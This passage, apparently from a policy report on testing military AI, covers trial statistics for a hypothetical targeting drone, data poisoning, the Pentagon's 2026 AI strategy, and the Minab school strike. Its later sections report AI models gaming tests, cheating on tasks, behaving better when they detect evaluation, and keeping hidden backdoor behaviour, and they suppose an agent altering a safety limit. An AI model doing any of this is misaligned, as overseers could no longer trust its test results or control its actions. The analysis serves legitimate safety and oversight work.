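Suppose each drone passes 20 friendly or civilian vehicles on its only flight, and the model mistakes one vehicle in 10,000 for an enemy tank. Each drone then has a 0.2 per cent chance of attacking the wrong vehicle. Such an attack would probably kill someone, so its severity is catastrophic. Its probability is occasional, and the combination makes the risk high. If the model mistook fewer than one vehicle in 20,000, the chance would fall below 0.1 per cent, the risk would drop to serious, and a less senior official could sign for it.

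Under the standard, numbers are preferable, but managers can use verbal estimates such as "unlikely, but possible" when data are missing. A manager without a measured error rate can therefore choose the row by judgement, and has a reason to choose the one that needs a less senior signature.

Engineers assess software under a separate procedure because its failures are hard to express as probabilities. They decide how thoroughly to examine it based on how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has. A drone that attacks without human approval would require the most thorough examination, which includes analysing the requirements, design and code as well as extensive safety testing. This analysis works for the code that arms the warhead but not for a neural network, so engineers must rely mostly on testing for the network.

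### How many clean trials are enough

If the model makes a dangerous mistake in a fraction *p* of its encounters and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* trials without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the error rate at which such a clean record would be only 5 per cent likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives a bound of about 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

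| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 50 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 60 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 600 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 164 years |

Moving the drone from high to serious risk would take about 60,000 clean trials, or more than three years at this pace.

If testers see a single failure, they need about 47,000 trials in total, instead of 30,000, to show an error rate below one in 10,000. Even a drone that errs once in 20,000 encounters, half the allowed rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a mistake. The Army would have to buy a much better drone than it needs or accept weaker proof.

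The trials must also be independent, and camera footage makes it easy to count the same trial many times. If a drone films 300 vehicles and testers extract 100 frames of each, they have 30,000 images but only about 300 encounters. If the model recognises a truck in one frame, it will probably recognise it in the next. The correct bound is therefore closer to one in 100 than to one in 10,000.

If testers use simulated trials to reach these numbers, the bound applies only to the model's errors in simulation. To extend it to real conditions, they would need enough live trials to show that simulated dust, glare and camouflage affect the model in the same way as the real ones.

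A better way to save trials is to divide the job between two safeguards. Suppose the drone attacks only if a camera model and a separate heat sensor both identify a tank, and each is wrong once in 100 encounters. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong once in 10,000 encounters, and testers can check each one with a few hundred trials. But a recently driven farm tractor may have a hot engine and the outline of an armoured vehicle, so both could mistake it for a tank. Engineers who claim that the errors are unrelated have to test that claim, preferably by looking for objects that both sensors misidentify.

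Not every AI-enabled system needs 30,000 trials. If a model only sorts photographs that an analyst will look at anyway, an error rate of one in 100 may be good enough, and testers could confirm that rate within a week. The expense of testing is hardest to avoid for weapons that kill without a further check, because their errors need to be rare.

### When the enemy, the terrain or the model changes

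The bound applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Suppose the Army runs all 30,000 trials without a mistake, but only 300 of them in snow. Testers can claim an error rate below one in 10,000 for the full mix of conditions, but only below one in 100 for snow, which is the figure that matters to a brigade taking the drones to Norway. Without any trials in snow, the test would provide no bound for that brigade.

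An enemy can deliberately change the conditions a weapon faces. In random trials, a certain pattern of netting may hide a tank from the weapon only once in 100,000 encounters, because hardly any vehicles carry that pattern. Once the enemy discovers that it works, every tank on the road may have it within a month. The directive requires tests against an adaptive enemy, but testers in peacetime have to guess how the enemy will adapt.

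Retraining changes the model, so testers cannot simply add trials of earlier versions to those of a new one, which may have lost an ability the old one had. If the contractor delivers a new version every 90 days, testers running 50 trials a day can complete 4,500 on each, enough to rule out an error rate above one in 1,500.

Testers can reuse recordings of those trials, however. Running the new version on 30,000 stored encounters might take an afternoon, and people would need to examine only the ones where its output differed from the old version's. This will catch many accidental losses in performance. It becomes less useful each time the contractor adjusts the model to correct an error on the same recordings, because the model may improve on those recordings without improving at the task. Testers therefore need some recordings that the contractor never sees. They also need fresh flights,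 because a model that steers the drone differently will receive images of the road from different angles.

A memorandum that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 shows how retesting can conflict with the demand for speed. It covers counter-drone weapons, so it could apply if the contractor sold a version of the imagined drone that hunts other drones. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk", according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reprints the Pentagon's announcement. Retraining the drone's model does not change its motor, warhead or radio. An official who therefore treats it as the same system will miss any new fault, because finding out whether retraining created a new risk requires testing.

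The memorandum also changes reviewers' incentives. They must treat delay as an operational risk and issue interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. A refusal requires a signed explanation to the task force in charge of counter-drone work, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If a reviewer does not answer within 30 days, the requester must notify the defence secretary's office.

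There is a good case for much of this. Reusing sound test results is sensible, since a base without working defences can lose people to a cheap drone while two services duplicate each other's paperwork. The announcement also states that the memorandum does not authorise compromising the safety of the public or service members. But the defence secretary's office will hear about a slow reviewer within weeks, while a rare fault may take years to appear. Vincent (2026) reported on 10 November, in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, that Hegseth had later issued a corrected copy of the guidance.

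Because no test can cover every future condition, the drones still need checking after fielding. A few hundred flights a day would soon produce more encounters than the whole test programme. Mistaken attacks would be hard to identify, since the drone destroys itself and often the evidence. The unit would have to save the last images from each flight and compare them with what soldiers or other aircraft later found on the road.

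### Testing against deception and corrupted data

Besides adapting to the drone, an enemy may study its model and deliberately try to make it fail, which is a security problem. The 2012 directive already listed enemy cyber attacks and infiltration among the causes of unintended engagements, along with human error and coding mistakes.

An enemy can deceive the finished model by using paint, netting or a decoy to change the camera image. Researchers have made image classifiers misread road signs by adding a few stickers. The enemy might hide a tank this way, causing the drone to waste a flight. Worse, the enemy might make a bus look like a tank so that the drone kills the people on board.

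Paul Scharre describes a trial in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) in which engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, spent six days with a group of Marines teaching a detection system to recognise people. On the seventh day, the Marines had to reach the system undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The system had learned what walking people look like. Six more days of walking would have added thousands of successful detections without exposing this weakness.

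Testers look for such weaknesses with a red team, a group whose job is to defeat the system. The 3 ÷ *n* rule does not apply to its results, because its members choose attacks they think are likely to work and learn from each attempt. Fifty failed attacks show only that this team could not fool the drone with the time and materials it had. Testers learn more by recording how much effort a successful attack took, whether it worked from other angles, and whether it still worked after retraining. The red team should have a copy of the model, since an enemy may capture a drone that failed to explode.

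Corrupted training data is harder to detect. Suppose an enemy agent at a company that labels images adds 200 pictures of tanks with a small orange triangle on the roof, labelled as civilian trucks. The model learns to classify any tank with the triangle as a truck. It recognises ordinary tanks perfectly, so it passes all 30,000 trials, but it then ignores every enemy tank with a triangle. More trials of the same kind would not help, because none of them would include the triangle.

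Engineers therefore have to examine the data as well as the drone. They can record who supplied each batch, have a second group relabel a sample, and look for small marks that always occur with the same label. They can also train another model on data from a source they trust and investigate where the two models disagree. These checks improve the odds of finding the triangle but don't guarantee it.

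A related Pentagon instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, requires teams that use AI to write or test software to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must also review and approve any change that AI makes to safety-critical functions. The instruction concerns AI as a programming tool, so it may not cover the pictures used to train a drone to recognise tanks, but the same kind of record would help investigators trace the orange triangles to the company that supplied them.

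### What auditors found in ten AI projects

Real projects can fall well short of this imagined test programme. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Pentagon carries out what it calls Responsible AI, its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and six supporting tenets in 2021, then divided the work into 64 tasks in a 2022 plan. The stated purpose was partly to speed adoption, since officers more readily adopt systems they trust.

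GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including all the armed services except the Coast Guard, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition. According to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report published by KJZZ, six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Seven expected continuous monitoring after fielding, which the tenets encourage, and the other three did not know whether it would happen.

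Finding risks is a purpose of testing, so the six who had identified risks are not necessarily the worrying ones. The four who had identified none may have had harmless or early-stage projects, or they may not have looked hard enough. Not knowing about monitoring is a clearer weakness. For a system like the imagined drone, it would mean nobody had arranged to notice when snow, new netting or a retrained model made the old test results obsolete.

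Four officials also told GAO that the requirements for their projects were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets. EconoTimes states the finding more strongly, reporting that none of the requirements in four projects matched the tenets. Either version matters for testing, because testers can hold a contractor only to the requirements.

More encouragingly, all ten had taken at least one step towards governing their project, and nine had set up oversight bodies or started to. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Marine Corps reported that the tools for Responsible AI were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force complained that companies' proprietary models concealed their data and algorithms. An Air Force tester without access to these could still fly the drone against decoys, but would have little chance of tracing corrupted training data.

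GAO warned that its ten projects cannot represent the whole department. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher. Even if GAO had chosen the ten at random, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent of all projects. The officials were also describing their own work. They answered between June and August 2025, so some projects may have improved since, although GAO updated its project summaries to March 2026.

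The evidence about the people meant to help these projects is firmer because it comes from the department's own records and officials. The Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks were still unfinished in April. A working council that lets different parts of the department share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department said they ran into problems during the gap that the council could have helped with. In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of CSET objected to treating this work as separate from military performance, saying responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI."

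GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter setting out its duties and meeting schedule, and that it address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email. But its officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was being reorganised, and by 22 October the department had carried out neither. NPR asked when it would do so and got no reply.

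Neither step would require a project to set an error limit or monitor a fielded weapon. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets are based on a memo and that "it's not a department instruction".

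## The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026

Although nobody had turned the Responsible AI tenets into binding orders, Pete Hegseth gave the whole department orders about the speed of AI adoption in a six-page memorandum signed on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). It was one of three coordinated memoranda of that date, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight. Hegseth called military AI a race "for the foreseeable future" and wrote that the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

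### What "imperfect alignment" may mean

Hegseth did not define alignment. If he meant what AI safety researchers mean by it, he was accepting that models would sometimes pursue goals their users did not intend. For example, an officer might ask an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) for the fastest supply route, and the agent might change a safety limit so that a dangerous route qualified.

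Hegseth may only have been telling offices not to wait until every plan and contract matched, which would risk some wasted money and duplicated work but few lives. In the two other places where he used a form of "align," he meant consistency with policy. He called the strategy "aligned with" the president's AI plan and required existing AI guidance to align with the memorandum. The disputed sentence also appears in a paragraph about adoption rates and cycle times that does not discuss how models behave.

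Hegseth was hardly asking the department to tolerate conflicts between a supplier's rules and the Pentagon's wishes, although "alignment" could also mean agreement between the two. A developer may train a model to refuse certain requests, even when an officer with a lawful order wants an answer, but Hegseth ordered the department to use models without such limits.

The ambiguity matters because a programme manager who wants to skip a test of an agent's behaviour can cite the sentence, even if Hegseth was thinking of paperwork. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, is more precise. It requires national security agencies to adopt AI designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but sets no pass mark for the last two. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which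 is close to the researchers' idea of alignment. Controllability is the ability to monitor and correct a system.

### How the memorandum rewards speed

Hegseth chose seven "pace-setting projects". One develops ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled systems, and another builds agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps that lead to an attack. A third, GenAI.mil, gives three million staff access to commercial AI models through a portal. Each project has a single leader, who must show progress every month to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which coordinates the Pentagon's AI work, measures how quickly the projects deploy and update their systems.

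Every service, combatant command and defence agency also had 30 days to name at least three more projects, which the AI office ranks by speed and impact. Future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

None of these measures counts errors, accidents or near misses. Suppose two teams start building tools that summarise intelligence reports, and each tool will produce 10,000 summaries a day. The first team deploys its tool after 20 days, with a serious mistake in one summary out of 1,000. The second deploys after 50 days, with a serious mistake in one out of 10,000. A year after the teams start, the first tool has made about 3,450 serious mistakes and the second about 315. The first team still ranks higher for speed, and it may have more users because its tool was available 30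 days earlier. Mission impact is the one measure that could reverse the ranking, but only if somebody looked for the mistakes.

Hegseth also ordered the AI office to get the latest models to users within 30 days of their public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". A supplier that wanted six more weeks to test a model for military use could therefore lose the contract.

Thirty days allows a lot of automated testing, since a language model can answer thousands of questions in an hour, but tests with people take longer. Suppose a model helps officers plan air defences, and testers can watch 50 realistic planning sessions a day. They could complete 1,500 in 30 days and, if none went wrong, rule out a rate of dangerous errors above one in 500. Security checks also have to fit within the 30 days. The Pentagon had authorised eight suppliers for its most secret networks by May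 2026. If each released a new model every four months, a single test team would have about 15 days per model, enough to rule out an error rate above one in 250.

The memorandum lists "test and evaluation and certification" among its "blockers", alongside contracting and hiring rules. Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

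Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, runs the board and also receives the monthly reports on speed. In the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, he said that "speed defines victory in the AI era". Under SUBSAFE, by contrast, the manager responsible for a submarine's schedule cannot exempt the submarine from a safety rule.

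### What the board cannot waive

The board has no power over laws, including the defence authorisation act for 2026, which Congress had passed a few weeks earlier. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes one section that bans AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from several hostile countries, and another that creates a team to assess AI models and oversee their use across the department.

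| Protection | Where it comes from | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing before full production of a major weapon | Federal law | No |
| The test director's approval of the operational test plan | Federal law | No |
| Live-fire tests of certain weapons and vehicles | Federal law | No, but the defence secretary can in limited cases |
| Ban on AI from DeepSeek and certain countries | 2026 defence act | No, but the defence secretary can make exceptions |
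| A department-wide framework for assessing AI models | 2026 defence act | No, but the Pentagon writes the framework |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Pentagon directive | Apparently |
| Named officials' signatures for known hazards | Pentagon standard | Apparently |
| Responsible AI tenets | Pentagon memorandum | Yes |

The board can apparently waive safety rules, because Hegseth made no exception for them. But the autonomous weapons directive already reserves waivers for the deputy secretary, and officials might dispute whether the board could bypass him. An under secretary's board presumably could not set aside the president's June memorandum, although the memorandum is not a statute.

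The strongest legal protections cover major weapons. A language model that the Pentagon rents from a software company is unlikely to count as one, so the ban on full production before operational testing would not stop a headquarters from using the model to recommend targets. Most of the tests required for such a model come from Pentagon policy, which the board can waive.

Even for a major weapon, the law requires a realistic test but does not set a minimum number of trials in snow or a maximum rate of hitting the wrong vehicle. The board could so waive the guidance that makes the test demanding while leaving the test itself in place. The test director could still reject a weak plan, if the office had enough staff to notice the weakness.

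### Old delays and field experiments

Removing some of the barriers was justified, and even a critical article in War on the Rocks calls it "long overdue". An authorisation to operate, which certifies that a system is secure enough for a government network, can take 12 to 18 months. If a supplier releases a new model every four months, a model that waits 15 months for approval will be three versions behind when it reaches users.

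Such an authorisation concerns security and does not establish whether a model gives sound advice, so granting it faster need not cause more accidents. Delay may even cause accidents if the newer model makes fewer mistakes. But somebody still has to retest each new version before officers rely on it.

Hegseth wanted operators to try AI early and report problems "within days not years". This resembles Jeffrey Ding's remedy for software accidents. That remedy works better for obvious faults, such as those in the touch screens on USS John S. McCain, than for rare ones, such as Patriot's false alarms.

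The memorandum also requires programme managers to buy systems with standard connections, so that a different company can replace one component without the original contractor's help. Hegseth justified this by the need for speed, but it is another useful safety measure, because a commander can withdraw a faulty model more easily if a replacement is available.

He also had reason to think that encouragement alone would change little. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counts this as the third such strategy in four years and notes that the Biden administration's 2023 version also promoted rapid adoption of commercial models. Field (2026) reports in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that lawmakers worried the Pentagon had not used flexible powers it already had. Deadlines and rankings give officials a reason to use those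 powers.

### Whether anyone would notice a bad model

The Pentagon can deploy models this fast without adding much risk only if it can quickly tell good ones from bad ones, and War on the Rocks argues that it cannot. The staff responsible for AI assurance began building clearer test procedures in spring 2026, then lost colleagues to a resignation scheme and an order to return to the office. The independent test office had already lost about half its people. The department therefore relies on benchmarks from suppliers, who want to sell their models.

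Public evidence is also old. The latest accuracy figures for Maven, a military targeting system, date from 2024, when it identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has since become more accurate than the analysts.

Language models make testing harder because their reliability varies widely between tasks. Leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions on a benchmark called HalluLens. Newer models may do better, and an officer who checks each answer against a document will catch many of the inventions. But good results on one task are weak evidence of reliability on another, so a new model needs tests for each important use.

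Haste could also slow the adoption that Hegseth wants to speed up. Officers who do not know when a model fails may refuse to use it, or stop after one bad experience. Others may trust it too much because it writes fluently and gives precise coordinates.

Hegseth's statement was public, so rivals may respond to it. In the two-team race described earlier, neither team knows any capability and both settle on a safety level of 0.75. If one team publicly cuts its level to 0.5, the other's best response is to cut its own to about 0.67. The chance of disaster then rises from 25 to 43 per cent. The first team wins more often, but its expected payoff falls from 0.375 to 0.30 because its AI fails more often. These numbers greatly exaggerate the harm from most military accidents, but the example shows how announcing a willingness to take risks can make a rival less careful.

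Defense One raised a separate problem about human control. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services had to permit "any lawful use", a demand at the centre of a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. Hegseth did not cancel the Pentagon's existing preference for human control over force, so commanders may disagree about how much of it they still need. A supplier's restriction can also be a warning that its model performs badly at a particular use, and removing the restriction would not improve the model.

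### Missed deadlines and missing records

The seven projects had six months, until 9 July, to give their first demonstrations. According to an article in War on the Rocks, they missed the deadline and the department has said nothing about their status. The article is the only public source for this, and some demonstrations could have taken place in secret. If the article is right, the orders have sped up the work less than Hegseth intended.

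The portal has also been slow to add new models. In January the Pentagon promised its staff Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon announced the addition of Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August. That was 231 days after the promise, nearly eight times the 30 days allowed for new models.

It is harder to find out what the board has done. War on the Rocks credits the Pentagon with clearing many barriers but names no waivers. Hegseth did not require the board to publish its waivers or report them to Congress. The board may have cancelled duplicate forms or excused a targeting tool from a test, and these would affect safety very differently.

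The same article claims that the president's June memorandum required deployment within a month. The White House's published text contains no such deadline, although a classified annex was to follow. The memorandum gave agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their purchasing procedures so that new models arrive quickly and to submit for review standard methods for testing AI in national security. These methods could make fast deployment safer if Congress pays for people to use them.

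### What Congress has done

Congress had already asked for more checks in the 2026 act. The framework for assessing models must include testing procedures, security requirements and "compliance with ethical principles", according to Lawfare. The act also gives lawmakers more information about autonomous weapons, including the Pentagon's legal analysis of them. The Institute for Law & AI lists a policy on waivers for these weapons among the act's notable provisions.

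For 2027, the House has tried to keep both the speed and the tests. The House Armed Services Committee's May draft, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would make the 30-day target a legal objective. It would cover only central platforms that serve many parts of the department, and would require attempts to break each system's security and a record of each version's performance. Deployments would have to meet all "applicable" test requirements in law, policy and guidance, but an official could argue that a Pentagon rule no longer applies once the board has waived it. The progress measures in this part of the draft also concern only time.

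Another part of the draft would supply the missing count of errors by having staff and contractors report AI incidents without fear of punishment, including near misses that could have caused significant harm. Congress would receive annual totals through 2031. If an incident called for a department-wide response, officials would have to write a plan to correct the fault and confirm that the safeguards were in place before anyone continued using the system. The Osprey's reviewers found no such check on whether the recommendations of three earlier inquiries had been carried out.

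A third provision would update the rules for AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences the use of force, even when a person makes the final decision. This would help close the gap that can leave a targeting model outside the reviews for autonomous weapons.

The committee approved the bill on 4 June with the rapid-deployment and incident-reporting provisions, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The full House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the bill still included the incident-reporting provision. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the Senate committee's bill has different priorities, including a department-wide system for deploying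 AI agents and a standard process for security approvals.

The two chambers still had to agree on a final text in mid-November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Defense Daily reported that Senator Tim Kaine expected them to settle it together with defence spending. Until they agree, the Pentagon has a target for speed but no legal duty to count AI incidents in this way.

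### An open trade, but an incomplete one

Hegseth openly stated the risk he was willing to take and signed his name to it, which gave Congress and the public something to challenge. This was better than the Osprey programme's years of silence about its gears.

But his comparison covers both a chatbot that drafts leave forms and agents that help to choose targets, whereas an official applying the military's safety standard accepts a known hazard in a particular system. He is probably right about the chatbot, since a mistake might waste ten minutes of somebody's time. For the agents, whether he is right depends on how often they err, who gets hurt and how much harm another month's delay for testing would cause in the field, none of which he estimated.

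The memorandum therefore doesn't prove that the Pentagon is taking more risk than its own aims justify. No public record links the strategy to an accident, and an urgent threat could make a hurried deployment worthwhile. The Pentagon's incentives still favour underweighting safety, because leaders see a project's speed every month but may never see its errors. Hegseth could have kept the 30-day target for office tools and required a measured error rate before any model helped select targets. He didn't make that distinction, and the omission is the memorandum's best evidence that he underweighted safety.

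## Frontier language models in military use

Fifty days after Hegseth signed the strategy, the United States went to war with Iran, and American forces used Claude, Anthropic's commercial language model, to help choose targets. Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that the software company Palantir built under a $1.3 billion Pentagon contract.

Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen, classifies possible targets and recommends weapons. Claude ranked the targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Errors in this work are harder to see than a misread photograph, because a well-written justification can still omit a nearby school.

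Accounts differ on how many targets the system produced. The Washington Post, cited by Military Times, reported that it generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. If the Post's figure is right, some of those targets probably came from elsewhere, such as lists planners had drawn up before the war. War on the Rocks credits Claude and Maven with generating and prioritising roughly 1,000 targets. Pentagon data put the total at 13,000 strikes over 38 days. None of these figures measures how many of the targets were correct.

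Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. If a reviewer needed half an hour for each target, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which 63 people could finish in one eight-hour shift. Careful checks were therefore feasible, even on the first day. They would be much harder at 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, the rate intelligence officials want Maven to reach. That would require about 500 people reviewing targets at any moment, or much shorter reviews. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

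### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, 28 February, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said at least 168 people died, while Bloomberg reported that 123 children died.

The Pentagon's investigators submitted findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed more examination. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Most of what the public knows about the cause therefore comes from officials speaking anonymously to reporters.

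Those officials broadly agree that the main cause was an old intelligence record. The building had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound but was walled off from the base some time between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed public entrances, a painted sports field, and pink and blue walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the school a military target when the agency passed the data to Central Command, according to The New York Times (2026). The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, citing Bloomberg, reports that an analyst had noticed some of the changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

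No public evidence shows that Claude or any other AI chose the school by itself. Former military officials told Semafor that people were to blame because they had fed Maven outdated data. AI may still have contributed indirectly. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding its deficiencies. If both accounts are right, some staff expected Maven to provide a check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility.

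Three of CNN's sources, however, said that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If officials were bypassing the existing warnings, better software would not have helped.

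The same strike could have happened without a language model. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that American forces commonly work from outdated imagery, but that an image is only the start of checking a target. After the attack, Palantir built AI tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Such a tool might have prevented the mistake by detecting a playground where the record showed a barracks.

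The leaked accounts also describe pressure to hurry. The order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets, and the Pentagon had cut staff who worked on protecting civilians. Haste can make sense against a missile launcher that may fire or move within the hour, but a building that had stood in the same place for years would still have been there the next day, so checking it again would have caused little military disadvantage. If officials did bypass the warnings, they accepted a risk to civilians that they could easily have reduced, which is strong evidence that they underweighted safety. That conclusion remains provisional until the Pentagon publishes its findings. A UN fact-finding mission has separately found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but that finding concerns the attack's legality and does not establish what part AI played.

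### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic and the Pentagon were in open dispute by the time the war began. Anthropic refused to waive its restrictions on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the talks broke down. According to The Cipher Brief, the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had never before applied to an American company, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February.

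Neither of Anthropic's restrictions would clearly have stopped Claude from ranking targets in Iran, provided that people approved the strikes. The dispute was about who may set such limits. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argued that elected officials and accountable military leaders should lead that debate, and that a private company's usage policy should not decide it. This is persuasive for ethical questions, such as whether a machine should ever choose whom to kill, but less so for restrictions that exist because the model is unreliable, since the developer may have the best evidence about that. War on the Rocks also questions leaving such decisions to companies, but argues that the Pentagon's weak testing undermines its claim to be the only judge of how to use the models.

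On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of suppliers authorised for its most secret networks from one to eight. Officers can now use one company's model to check another's, but the check works only if the models make different mistakes. Eight models using the same out-of-date record could all misidentify a school as a naval base. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon has not increased its testing staff or equipment to match the expansion.

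### Errors that ordinary tests miss

The hypothetical drone performed a single task, but the same language model may rank targets, translate intercepted calls and write software, with a different error rate for each task.

The available figures come from other kinds of work. War on the Rocks reports that leading models, which it does not name, invented answers to as many as 94 per cent of the HalluLens benchmark's questions about things that do not exist. An officer who asked about a unit that had never existed might get a convincing description of it. More recent figures concern cheating, where a model passes a test by improper means. CNAS (2026) reported in July that METR, a non-profit evaluator, had found cheating in at least one in six of frontier models' successes on its hardest tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute found that every frontier model it tested had cheated or tried to.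 Neither result can be converted into a rate of bad targets, but both are reasons to put less trust in a supplier's list of passed tests.

CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper by Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu, explains why such behaviour differs from ordinary unreliability. In one experiment, researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects by having people judge its attempts on camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. In another, an agent that always found a coin at the right-hand end of a course learned to go right, and ignored the coin when the researchers moved it.

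A targeting model could go wrong in the same way if its developer rewarded it whenever officers approved its recommendations. It might learn to write persuasive justifications instead of finding valid targets. A more capable version would then be more dangerous, because officers would catch fewer of its errors. The training would also worsen automation bias by rewarding the fluent writing that leads people to trust the model.

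Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. In some of Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, indicated over 80 per cent of the time that it might be under test, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. When researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with that awareness, it misbehaved more. If a model misbehaves in one real task out of 100, but recognises 80 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those, testers will measure a rate of one in 500. Running more tests would make them more confident in that figure without correcting it.

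Training can leave other faults that tests do not reveal. Anthropic's researchers built models to behave normally until a trigger appeared. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and further safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. An enemy might plant such a trigger in training data, as in the drone example, and a military that rents a commercial model usually cannot trace that data.

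Military work may make alignment harder as well as more important. Developers often train models to be honest and helpful, but an officer may need one that withholds secrets from people without clearance or helps to deceive an enemy. The model must do this only when authorised, and must never withhold secrets from its own commander or help to deceive them. The Pentagon AI office's lexicon defines alignment as a measure of whether models "represent human preferences or values". That definition is hard to test against because it does not specify whose preferences count or how closely the model must follow them.

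### Safety terms and risk thresholds

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies have weakened military standards by changing the meaning of established safety terms. One such term is "risk threshold", the level of risk above which somebody must act. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that engineers should measure risk and that a democratic society should decide how much to accept.

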